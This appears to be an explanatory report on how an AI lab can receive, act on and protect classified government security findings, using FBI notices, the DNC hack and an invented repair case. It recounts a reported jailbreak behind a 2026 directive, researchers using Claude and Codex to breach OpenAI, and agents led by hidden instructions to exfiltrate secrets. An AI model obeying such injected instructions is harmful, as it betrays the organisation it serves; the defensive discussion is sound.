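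| Were dissatisfied overall | 4 |
| Volunteered information to their local FBI office | 13 |

One company received a thorough notice about an intrusion that had happened nine months earlier, but it had trouble recovering logs from that far back and had to hire an outside firm. In another case, the FBI notified the wrong person. Even so, most of the 14 thought highly of the agents they dealt with, according to the inspector general's summary (DOJ OIG, 2019).

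Even if the fourteen victims had been a random sample, the true share whose notice came late or gave little detail could have been anywhere from about 23 to 77 per cent. The auditors also picked them from the FBI's own database, so they missed any victim the FBI had failed to record or warn. The FBI's overall performance was therefore probably somewhat worse than the sample suggests.

The database was too poor for the auditors to work out how long the FBI usually took to warn victims. Of 31 field agents interviewed, 29 did not use the type of request designed for victim notices, and five had never heard of it. At least 61 entries recorded the FBI notifying a victim before anyone had observed the incident. In one national security case, the auditors could find only 34 per cent of the notices they checked.

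Some FBI agents avoided registering organisations as victims because registration could trigger an official letter about victims' rights. One agent feared that the letter would upset a fragile agreement letting the FBI watch the intruder inside the victim's network. A notice helps the victim, but the FBI also hopes to gain intelligence from it, and a lab should bear this in mind when an agent asks to monitor its servers. The lab has no obligation to agree unless the FBI has a court order or other legal process.

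The FBI accepted all the recommendations addressed to it, including a timeliness standard, minimum content for every notice, and an arrangement with the NSA to get unclassified wording faster.

### Changes since the audit

When a county's election system was hacked, the FBI used to treat the county as the victim and notify only the county. In May 2019 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, announced that Russian hackers had got into two Florida counties in 2016, but he couldn't name them because he had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the FBI. In January 2020 the FBI changed its policy so that it would also notify the state's chief election official.

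CISA has had some success with unclassified warnings. In 2023 it began using tips from researchers and companies to warn organisations that criminals had entered their networks and were about to lock their files. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings that year. They can be specific because their sources are rarely secret, so they are a poor guide to how much an intelligence agency could tell an AI developer.

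Recipients still find it difficult to tell whether a warning is genuine. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined a Chinese theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud, suggested alerts similar to the Amber Alerts that American police send to phones about missing children. Warnings can also still arrive late, as they did for Treasury's security staff in 2023 and 2024.

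### The Democratic National Committee

In September 2015 an FBI agent, Adrian Hawkins, phoned the Democratic National Committee to warn that Russian hackers had compromised at least one of its computers. The switchboard put him through to the help desk. Yared Tamene, the contractor who answered, had no way to tell whether the call was a prank, he wrote in a memo the New York Times later obtained. He looked up the hackers' nickname, "the Dukes", quickly searched the logs and found no sign of them.

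Hawkins left several messages in October, but Tamene did not return them because he had nothing to report. In November Hawkins called again to say that a committee computer was communicating with Russia. It took until March 2016, and at least two meetings in person, for Tamene's team to satisfy itself that Hawkins worked for the FBI. The committee installed better monitoring in April and soon found an intruder, about seven months after the first call.

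The FBI may have had a good reason to explain so little. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had had access to the hackers' network since 2014 and had passed what it saw to the Americans. But Hawkins could have proved who he was without mentioning any source, and the FBI could have gone to the committee's leaders when the help desk stopped answering. James Comey, then the FBI's director, told Congress in 2017 that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have walked over to the committee's office himself.

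The committee's failure was just as serious. Tamene could have checked Hawkins's identity in an afternoon. He also searched without a particular target, so finding nothing was weak evidence, but he treated it as conclusive.

It is less certain that a quick response would have prevented the damage. A second Russian group, from military intelligence, stole the emails that WikiLeaks published in July 2016. It entered the network separately in April and took thousands of emails in late May and early June, when the committee had already hired a security firm. Monitoring that began in the autumn would have had a better chance of catching this group entering the network, but detection would not by itself have stopped the theft.

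### The duty to warn

US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn, but only about violence. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in July 2015, an agency that acquires credible and specific information about a planned killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim, whether or not the victim is American. Officials can waive the duty in some cases, such as when a warning would unduly endanger sources or methods, but they must record the decision.

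No equivalent directive covers the theft of data. The closest is President Obama's 2013 cybersecurity order, which required departments to set up a process for quickly sending threat reports to the organisations that hackers target. The order makes prompt warning a policy, but a company can't enforce it.

The Attorney General's guidelines are stricter but narrower. They define a victim as someone who has suffered direct harm from a crime. A lab whose weights a foreign service plans to steal next month has not yet suffered such harm, and neither has a lab that agreed to let government testers in. The FBI can warn such a lab as a "targeted entity", and often would, but the guidelines don't require it to. This is another reason for the test agreement to require a prompt warning.

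### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

A company can disregard a government warning that gives little detail, but it has to obey an order even when the order is vague. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest quickly enough to be sure of complying, so it switched off both models for all customers.

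According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. The company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

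The dispute was about a model's safeguards, not the security of the lab's network, and it doesn't seem to have involved a secret government tool. Anthropic understood that someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government. It found a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and watched a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

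The officials' side is much harder to reconstruct. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Press reports attributed it to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The most likely legal authority was a 2018 export law that lets his department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad.

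As far as is known, the officials' position was that a bypass existed and that foreigners should not have access until somebody had dealt with it. Their concern was plausible, because a trick that exposes minor flaws in one program might expose serious ones in another, and publishing it would teach it to everybody. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the problem small. It had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. That is fairly strong evidence about the safeguards in general, but it doesn't settle what officials had seen.

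Anthropic could do more than most recipients with an account that gave little detail, because it had the model and could try the technique itself. But it couldn't be sure it had tested what worried officials. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the people best able to investigate may have lost access to the models they needed to examine.

Access returned on 1 July. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA had also lost Mythos 5 during the dispute, so the order took away a tool the government was using for its own defence.

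### What developers learn from the classified model tests

Ten days before the directive, the president signed the order that set up the classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also requires agencies to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Its only guidance on when agencies should share results is "as appropriate", which it doesn't define. It sets no deadline and gives developers no enforceable right to a result.

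The NSA's director may not be the one who decides what to share, although Senator Budd's office assumed so. The text gives the director "such a determination", which more naturally means the decision that a model is covered. On that reading, the agencies that run the tests would decide together what to tell the lab.

A developer should at least learn whether its model is covered, since the order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask. But a yes or no would not reveal which tests the model passed or what it did in them. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the NSA makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

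A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. These are reasons to keep the questions secret, but not to withhold a general account of the result, such as "the model can find flaws in widely used software but can't yet exploit them unaided".

The framework was finished by the start of August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Three months later, the government withheld the seven-page framework, partly under the Freedom of Information Act exemption for classified information. Either officials had classified some of it in the meantime, or the first description was wrong.

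The refusal came in a lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of withheld records. They include 28 messages, nearly all emails, that officials sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September to identify the "trusted partners" who could have early access to a model. The group had not asked for test results, so we can't tell from the list whether the labs received any.

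An older channel may be more informative. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, announced agreements with developers that allow testing in classified settings. NIST (2026), its parent agency, says the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, which would be difficult if developers never heard what testers had found. Officials reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its findings, but that does not necessarily affect what it tells developers privately.

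### Handling a vague notice

Suppose an FBI agent phones the invented lab with this message:

> Foreign hackers may have had access to the systems that manage your servers. We recommend that you review them.

The lab should first **verify the sender**. Whoever takes the call should end it politely and ring the FBI field office on its published number. An impostor might ask staff to describe the network or install a "monitoring" program, so they should do neither until they have confirmed that the agent is genuine. Ideally, the head of security will already have met someone at the field office. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Early Warning. Organisations register their internet addresses and contacts in advance, so that a notice reaches someone who is expecting it. Staff should discuss the call by phone or in person, because an intruder may be reading their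 email.

While one person checks the caller, another should preserve the logs. Suspending automatic deletion takes little effort and does no harm if the call is a hoax. The lab should copy the records somewhere that the administrators of the affected systems can't alter them, and avoid restarting machines, which would erase their memory. A lab should keep at least a year of records for its weight servers, because it may learn of an intrusion as late as the company that found out after nine months.

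The lab can then ask for a time window and one observable, such as an internet address or a file name, that would appear in its records. A two-week window would reduce a year of logs to one twenty-sixth. The agent may need another agency's permission to answer, and a request for one address is more likely to be approved than a request for the report. If the agent can't give dates, the lab can ask whether the activity was in the last month, the last three months, or earlier.

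The next step is the **search by hypothesis**. Each hypothesis should include a way the intruder might have behaved, the records that would show it, and a result that would count as evidence of it.

| Hypothesis | Records to search | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is using a stolen administrator password | Logins to the management systems | A login while the password's owner was on holiday |
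| Someone reached the controllers from the testing network | Traffic between the two | Any connection that the engineers can't explain |
| Someone has copied the weights | Data leaving the weight servers | A transfer far above the usual size |

The second search matters because the first could miss the intruder. In the hypothetical case, the secret flaw lets an attacker get past the controllers' login without a password, so the login records might show no sign of the intrusion.

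Before starting, managers should agree on a **stopping rule** for searching. Each search that finds nothing lowers the chance that an intruder has been in, and a search more likely to detect an intruder lowers it further. If that chance is *p* before a search (0.5 if managers think it is even), and the search would find a real intruder with probability *d*, the chance after an empty search is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

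| Search that finds nothing | Chance it would have found a real intruder | Remaining chance of an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50% |
| Logins | 60% | 29% |
| Traffic to the controllers | 50% | 17% |
| The controllers' own software | 50% | 9% |
| An outside firm's search | 50% | 5% |

In this invented example, the first search removes 21 percentage points of doubt and the last removes only four, provided the searches fail independently. A skilled intruder who had deleted the logs could escape several searches at once, and the doubt would then fall more slowly.

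A reasonable rule might be to stop after three searches or ten days, whichever comes first, and to resume if the FBI provides anything new. A 9 per cent chance of an intruder near the model weights is still too high to ignore, but the engineers' time is then probably better spent replacing the administrators' passwords and rebuilding their two machines than searching a fourth time.

Finally, the lab should **report back** on what it searched, even if it found nothing. Tamene's silence in October 2015 left Hawkins unable to tell whether anyone had looked. A reply that says only "We found nothing" is not much better. If the lab says it searched the controllers' traffic from 10 to 24 February, an agent who knows those dates are wrong can ask for permission to say so.

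## Getting the weakness fixed by engineers who have not seen the finding

An FBI agent who isn't allowed to explain a warning can end the call, but a cleared engineer works alongside the colleagues who will do most of the repair and has to face their questions.

The Pentagon has this difficulty with its own staff. A 2018 GAO report on weapon systems, as summarised by the university publication AMU Edge, found that intelligence agencies would not give programme officials specific details of a cyberattack on the officials' own system because the details were classified. R Street Institute's *Reducing Cyber Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* objects that such secrecy keeps the people responsible for a system from understanding the threat to it.

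### How an ordinary work ticket can break the rules

Most companies assign repairs through tickets, which are entries in a shared system that tracks jobs. Suppose one of the lab's two cleared engineers comes back from reading the Secret page about the controllers' login and writes this:

> Update the remote-management controllers on all weight servers today. Attackers can skip the login on versions before January.

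The second sentence is Secret because it paraphrases the classified report, even though the engineer copied none of the report's wording. Under eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, company staff make a derivative classification decision when they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information. The engineer must mark the new text with their name, its source and a declassification date, and may not put it on the lab's ordinary network.

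The first sentence is harder to judge. Anyone may install a manufacturer's public update, and an instruction to do so doesn't restate a secret. But if everyone knows that the writer spent yesterday in a government office, the word "today" suggests that something is wrong with the old version. Whether that makes the sentence classified depends on the agency's guidance, and the regulation leaves the final decision to the agency. A security chief should therefore ask the agency before writing the ticket.

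The regulation restricts uncleared colleagues less. The government can classify information that a company produces outside a classified contract only if that information incorporates classified information the company had already received. An uncleared engineer who examines the controllers unprompted and finds the broken login may therefore write it down and discuss it. It is much less clear whether the engineer may do so if a cleared colleague told them where to look.

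These rules bind companies in the government's industrial security programme. A lab without a facility clearance is outside the programme, but its cleared engineers have signed nondisclosure agreements, so the careless ticket could still get them into trouble.

### Cleaning up a spill

A spill occurs when someone puts classified information on a system that has no authorisation to hold it. According to a federal standard quoted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2015), many spills happen because the information seemed less sensitive at first. A hurried ticket can cause a spill in the same way. By the time anyone notices, the ticket system has probably emailed the ticket to several people and copied it into a nightly backup. At an AI lab, a coding agent working through the queue may have read it too.

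The national rules are in the Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008). They cover private systems even if the owner has no government contract. In that case, the agency must still ensure that someone investigates, and the other steps apply "to the extent practical". The investigators have to answer 15 questions, including who had access to the information, which servers it passed through and who was responsible.

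The instruction lists seven remedies, from ordinary deletion to "forfeiting the media", which means giving up the disks. It sets no time limit, and there is no public figure for how long a typical clean-up takes. On premises that an agency controls, equipment usually doesn't have to be wiped until it leaves the building. A lab can't count on that delay, so its engineers could lose their laptops halfway through the repair.

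The choice of remedy depends partly on cost, disruption and any earlier agreement between the two organisations. The lab should therefore use the test agreement to settle what happens after a spill, perhaps reserving forfeiture for disks that have held Top Secret information. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump re-established the committee in June 2026 and made the NSA's director the national manager for these systems. New instructions may follow, so the lab should also ask which rules apply.

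Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a cleared company must also immediately start an inquiry into any suspected loss or compromise of classified information, and promptly report any that the inquiry confirms. Its final report must include the full name and Social Security number of the person mainly responsible, their record of earlier incidents and any disciplinary action. DISA's *Leaks and Spillage Job Aid*, a guide for senior leaders from the Pentagon's information systems agency, lists possible consequences ranging from administrative sanctions to criminal prosecution. An accidental disclosure in one ticket will probably bring a mild penalty, but an engineer who has read that list may prefer to write nothing, which would leave the servers vulnerable.

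Staff who fear punishment may also hide a spill. C4ISRNET's *Why agencies need to prevent a classified spillage* (2020) quotes an inspector general's account of a spill that left classified information on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years. For cloud contracts, the Pentagon's purchasing guidance, *PGI 239.7602-1 General*, requires the contracting officer to give the company the name of an official to contact about a spill. A lab should get the name and phone number of such an official before the test.

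### What the cleared engineers can say instead

The safest course is to paste the agency's approved sentences into the ticket. The cleared engineer can't safely improvise answers to follow-up questions, so the agency should also approve replies to the ten or so most likely ones. The lab is better placed than the agency to guess those questions, and the regulation allows companies to help draft classification guidance.

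The engineers can also justify the repair on public grounds. In the invented case, the manufacturer recommends its January update to everyone, and the lab's own dated list of weaknesses may already mention the remote-management system, both of which colleagues can check. But public grounds usually support making a repair some time this quarter, which doesn't help much if it's needed tonight, and there may be none for a flaw with no public fix. The reason given must also be true, because security engineers are good at spotting false explanations and would trust the next instruction less.

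A package of hardening tasks partly conceals from outsiders which one matters, but it also conceals this from the people doing the work. A team that has finished 11 of 12 tasks will feel that it has nearly finished, though the twelfth may be the one that fixes the weakness the testers used. In the 2018 report, GAO describes a military system on which staff had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment. The testers took control through the same weaknesses again. Officials said they had identified a solution but for some reason had not implemented it, and they blamed contractor error. If known weaknesses can go unfixed, a disguised one surely can. The lab should count a package as unfinished until every task is done.

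Finally, government engineers who have read the whole report could work alongside the lab's staff and make the changes themselves, as part of the technical support that the White House memorandum allows. But they wouldn't understand the lab's servers, and the lab's reviewers would have to approve changes they couldn't fully assess. Someone at the lab might also later undo a change while tidying up the settings, because nobody there knows what it was for.

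### From the briefing to the closed ticket

Suppose the lab has 400 servers that hold model weights, and two of its engineers are cleared but none of their managers are. Under the classification guide suggested earlier, the lab's own network mistake is unclassified for named repair staff, and the flaw in the controllers' login is Secret.

On 11 March, two days after the test, the pair read the Secret pages in a government office. They leave with the working tearline, a few approved sentences and a phone number.

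On 12 March they paste the approved wording into two tickets. In the first, they ask colleagues to block all connections to the controllers except those from the two administration machines. The other ten engineers are allowed to know about this mistake, so nobody argues, and by late afternoon the block is in place with an alarm on it.

The second ticket is to update all software on the weight servers within seven days. On 13 March the engineer who runs the servers objects that the previous day's change has closed the hole, and that the manufacturer calls its January release routine. The objection is sensible, but an intruder who took over an administration machine could still get past the login, and the pair can't tell the engineer that. When they reply that the government has given the lab good reason to do the update first, the engineer asks what the reason is.

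On 16 March the dispute reaches a manager. The update would take 80 servers out of use each day for five days, which loses as much computing time as switching off all 400 for one day. She wants to wait for planned maintenance in August. The pair can't tell her why August is too late. They don't know, because the intelligence that a foreign service plans to break in before July is in a Top Secret compartment. They phone the agency, and the next day an official who has seen the intelligence sends the manager one more approved sentence, saying that the advice still applies after the network change and that the work should not wait for August. After reading it, she agrees not to wait.

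The update begins on 18 March. By the evening of 20 March, the engineers have marked 240 servers as complete, but one of the cleared pair sees in the inventory that all their controllers are still running December's software. The lab's update tool only handles operating systems and applications, and the controllers need a different one. Telling the others they forgot the controllers would point them to the secret, so the engineer calls the agency, which approves adding "including all firmware" to the ticket. The others then update the remaining 160 servers, controllers included, go back over the first 240, and finish on 27 March.

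On 30 March the testers return, run the secret program from an administration machine against 130 servers chosen at random, and get into two. The agency reports a fail, adding only that some servers don't meet the instruction. The uncleared engineers compare the inventory with purchase records and find six servers that were away for repair during the update. They fix those on 31 March, the servers pass the second retest on 1 April, and the pair close the ticket on 2 April.

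If all twelve engineers had been allowed to read about the login, they could have updated all 400 controllers by 18 March. Secrecy therefore delayed the work by nine days, nearly all because of an argument about priority and one vague phrase. The lab could have avoided some of the delay by showing the standard sentences to an uncleared engineer before the test and asking exactly what they would do if they received them.

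### Uncleared directors and executives

The manager in the example could have kept refusing. At a company with a facility clearance, the cleared engineers could then have appealed to its cleared senior official, who could have read the Secret page and overruled her. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires that official to make decisions based on classified threat reporting.

A resolution can exclude a director or executive from all classified information or only from the higher levels. This keeps the secret from that person but gives the cleared engineer no authority. The resolution also states that the excluded person can't adversely affect classified contracts. Updating the lab's own servers is arguably ordinary company business, so an excluded director could probably vote against paying for it without contradicting the resolution. But if the director knew that the request came from a classified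 finding, the government might well ask whether the exclusion was working.

If the chief executive is replaced during a repair, the successor may not yet have a clearance. eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lets the board temporarily exclude the new chief executive while the government decides on one, as long as a cleared employee can carry out the security duties. The board can't do this for the facility security officer or the official responsible for insider threats. The temporary resolution omits the statement that the excluded person can't adversely affect classified contracts, presumably because no chief executive could honestly agree to it.

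A lab without a facility clearance has no cleared chief executive, so its board should delegate authority before the test. It could let a named cleared person take the weight servers out of service for a total of two days, and spend up to a fixed sum, without giving a reason. Afterwards the directors can ask what it cost and whether the retest succeeded, both of which should be unclassified. The principle is the same as letting a shift supervisor evacuate a factory over a suspected gas leak, though some directors will dislike approving spending without knowing the reason.

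### What a successful retest proves

Only the testers can check the repair against the secret program, and they need to try from two places. The new block should stop an attempt from the software-testing network before it reaches a login, so the testers also need to try from an administration machine to test the login itself. If the agency tried only from the software-testing network, the lab could pass without having updated anything.

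If six of 400 servers are still unrepaired, a random sample of 20 has only a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The testers would need to sample 127 servers for a 90 per cent chance. But each test may leave traces of the secret program, so the agency will want to run as few as it can. It would be better for the lab to compare its inventory with its purchase records before the testers come back, and for the testers then to try only a handful of machines.

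The agency should grade the alarms separately. GAO found cases in which detection systems correctly flagged the testers but staff didn't notice, once because the warning light was always red. In other tests, the logs recorded the intrusion but nobody read them. The lab should pass this part only if a person notices the attempt and responds within an agreed time.

A successful retest shows only that one attack program failed, from particular starting points, on one day. The controllers may have another flaw, and later changes may reopen the first route. GAO describes a system that restricted what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. A retest that checked only the restrictions might well have missed this.

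The closed ticket should record what the engineers changed and the date and result of the retest. The cleared pair can put the rest in a classified addendum, which the regulation recommends when only a small part of a document is classified. If the lab has no approved storage for the addendum, they can leave it with the agency. To stop anyone from undoing the repair later, the lab can set an automatic alarm for out-of-date firmware on any weight server.

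Some weaknesses will have to wait for new equipment or a break in training. The Pentagon inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) recommended that one military command rank all the unfixed weaknesses its red teams had found, address the high-risk ones immediately, and put any it couldn't fix at once into a plan approved by the commander. The audit followed up on problems from a 2013 report, and the government's oversight website still lists four of the inspector general's recommendations as open. A lab that postpones a repair should set a deadline and assign the repair to someone with the authority to pay for it.

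## Keeping the findings from being stolen

Until the lab has closed every hole, anyone who steals a written finding can use it to work out how to reach the model weights. The government's classification rules apply only to the classified report. The working tearline, the lab's repair notes and the retest results are unclassified, so the lab needs its own rules for them. The agency can mark the tearline "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material below the classified levels, but the label's handling rules bind a company only if it has agreed to them.

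### Why a list of weaknesses is worth stealing

An intruder who gets into a large company usually spends weeks or months working out how its network is laid out, and each probe might set off an alarm. The working tearline would save a thief most of that effort. The thief would learn from a few sentences which network to start from, which controllers to attack, and that the testers had set off no alarms when they did the same.

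The list loses value to a thief as engineers fix the flaws on it. The best figures on this come from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. An attacker got into Bugzilla, Mozilla's database for tracking flaws, apparently with a password that a privileged user had reused on another website. The attacker had access from at least September 2014 and read 185 restricted entries, 53 about severe flaws. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) lists how long each severe flaw stayed open after the attacker read about it.

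| Time until Mozilla fixed the flaw | Severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Already fixed | 43 |
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

About four-fifths of the severe flaws were therefore of little use by the time the attacker read about them. But somebody exploited one of the other ten against visitors to a Russian news site, taking private data from those who used Firefox, and Mozilla (2015) believes the attacker learned of that flaw from Bugzilla. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had used the three flaws that went unfixed for months.

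A lab can make a stolen finding worthless more easily than Mozilla could, because a mistake in the lab's own settings exists in one place and disappears when the engineers correct it. A browser flaw stays useful to attackers against everyone who hasn't installed the update. The secret flaw in the controllers' login is more like the browser flaw, so the classified report stays sensitive after the lab finishes its repair.

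### Thefts of findings

In early 2013 a skilled hacking group broke into Microsoft and reached its database of unfixed flaws in products such as Windows. Five former employees interviewed for *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017) said that little more than a password protected the database. Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months, but it did not tell customers about the theft.

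Microsoft later checked whether hackers had used the stolen information against other organisations. It found that hackers had used some of the same flaws, but concluded that they could have learned of those flaws elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to settle this. It relied on automatic crash reports to show when attacks began, and sophisticated attacks rarely cause a crash. Mozilla could be much more precise because Bugzilla's logs recorded which entries the attacker had opened and when.

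F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment that companies and governments use to manage and protect the traffic to their applications. It discovered intruders in its network on 9 August 2025. According to Underhill's *F5 Breach* (2025), F5 announced on 15 October that they had taken some of BIG-IP's source code and information about undisclosed flaws. The intruders had been in the network for at least 12 months, so they may have known about some flaws long before customers could install a fix. A week after the announcement, in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5 reported no sign that anyone was exploiting those flaws and conceded that its controls had been "uneven".

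The following March, F5 learned that one of the flaws it had patched in October was much worse than it had thought. The company had believed attackers could only use the flaw to disrupt the equipment, but Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that they could run their own programs on the equipment and that some were already doing so. Nothing public shows that these attackers had seen the stolen files, and they could have studied the October patch or found the flaw themselves. Still, a lab should be slow to relax its rules for a finding it considers minor, since its first rating may be wrong.

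From 23 to 26 January 2024, intruders had access to the system where CISA kept security assessments of chemical plants. They may have seen descriptions of the plants' vulnerabilities, alarms and barriers. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that the data was encrypted, that the intruders did not have access to the keys, and that CISA found no evidence of copying. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse the previous July, so CISA was still holding the assessments six months after the inspections they were for had ended.

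### Thefts of attack tools

A stolen tool can do wider harm than a stolen finding, which endangers one organisation, because the tool works against anyone who has the flaw it exploits. From summer 2016 through 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool, but many organisations had not installed the fix by May. That month, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. WannaCry and a later attack, NotPetya, both caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

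The NSA had lost its exclusive use of some tools even earlier. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that an espionage group was using a variant of one of them in March 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released the original. The group may have reconstructed the tool after seeing the NSA use it. An agency that runs a secret program on a lab's servers similarly risks someone observing the program and reconstructing it.

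The theft from FireEye, a security company, did much less damage, as far as anyone knew at the time. In December 2020 the company disclosed that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its red team used on customers (FireEye, 2020). FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen tools, and CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) mentions no reports of misuse either. FireEye published hundreds of countermeasures and a list of flaws for its customers and others to fix. It could publish so much because the tools relied on known methods. An agency that lost the secret program in the invented case could not tell people how to block it without revealing the flaw in the controllers.

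Insiders also steal tools. Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, took at least eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The contractor was supposed to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Justice Department. In 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

### Break-ins at AI developers

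No AI developer has publicly reported the theft of red-team findings, but intruders have accessed systems where staff might keep them. Fortune (2024) repeated a New York Times report that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about the company's technology. If engineers had discussed an unfixed weakness there, the hacker could have read that too.

In the summer of 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and then reported how they had done it. They began with OpenAI's public user forum, which still ran an old version of image-processing software with a flaw that the software's developers had fixed about a year earlier. The forum shared a login system with OpenAI's internal systems, and a mistake in the settings let the researchers take over employees' accounts. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity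 researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

The accounts gave the researchers access to OpenAI's internal code. The researchers might also have reached anything the employees had connected to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, such as email and Slack messages. They proved their access without reading anything sensitive by having an employee's Codex propose a change to the company's main code base, according to their explanation quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). A thief with the same access could have asked Codex to look for every document about an unfixed weakness.

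### Storing and destroying the lab's copies

A report should not be stored on the network it describes. An intruder who had already used the route through the controllers would learn from the report that the testers had found it, roughly how long the lab would take to close it, and which other routes they had missed. After the 2013 theft, Microsoft separated its flaw database from the corporate network and required a second proof of identity. OpenAI's experience suggests that a separate network also needs a separate login system, because otherwise an intruder may be able to use one stolen account to enter both networks.

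The simplest way to store a short finding is on a laptop that never connects to a network, kept in a safe with one or two printed copies. An unclassified finding doesn't need an accredited secure room, though a lab that has one could use it.

The lab should name each reader before the finding arrives and write down what that person will do with it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI models better. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that few machines hold the information and few people know all of it. They contrast insights with model weights, which are enormous files that a lab can keep on guarded servers. Somebody can give away an insight in conversation, and the same is true of a red-team finding.

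Each copy should have a number and a named holder, as Top Secret documents do. If the layout also differs slightly from copy to copy, a leaked photograph may show whose copy it came from. The wording should be the same in every copy, so that nobody can learn anything by comparing two of them.

The lab can also store the weakness apart from its location. For the invented test, the first sheet might be:

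> Machines on network A can reach the controllers of the servers in group B. No alarm goes off.

One sheet could describe the flaw using the labels A and B, and a second, kept in another safe, could identify A as the software-testing network and B as the servers that hold the weights. A thief with only the first sheet would know that the lab had made a mistake, but not where. Splitting the finding this way is worth doing at a company with dozens of networks, but at a lab with three, the thief could try each one, and the engineers making the repair need both sheets anyway.

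Findings should stay out of email, chat and the general ticketing system, which all make copies automatically. In the hypothetical repair, even the first ticket, which gave no reasons, would have shown a thief where to look until the engineers put the block in place that afternoon. The lab should restrict such a ticket to the people doing the work and open it only when they are ready to start.

The lab also needs a record of who opened each file or took a paper copy from the safe, kept where the readers can't alter it. A decoy can reveal a theft that the record misses. The lab writes a false finding about a server that has no real use and stores it with the genuine findings. If anybody tries to connect to that server in the way the false finding describes, someone has probably read the file. The person in charge of repairs must know which finding is false, or an engineer may spend a day trying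 to fix a flaw that doesn't matter.

After a successful retest, the lab should destroy all but one copy of the finding, unless a court or Congress has asked for the copies. The remaining copy is useful if the lab later needs to check whether an earlier intruder took the same route. The closed ticket already records what the engineers changed. Destroying the copies is much harder if the finding has been on the ordinary network, because old versions survive in backups. Encrypting each file with its own key helps, since destroying every copy of the key makes every copy of the file unreadable.

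### Assistants that search internal documents

AI labs use their own products heavily, and many of those products can search a company's documents. An assistant can usually search any file the person asking is allowed to open, including files that person has never noticed. If somebody has saved the tearline in a shared folder and an engineer asks why the testing network can no longer reach the weight servers, the assistant may find the tearline and summarise it in the answer. The summary then stays in the conversation history, and perhaps in the assistant's memory, as new copies that nobody has numbered.

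AI agents that work for hours without supervision add to the risk because they often have broader permissions than a single employee. An outsider can also hide instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them may search for secrets and send them out.

No AI agent or assistant should have access to the lab's store of findings, and people who read the findings should not connect assistants to accounts that contain them. The lab can check this by logging in as several ordinary employees and asking the assistant about the decoy. If the assistant can describe it, the real findings are probably exposed too.

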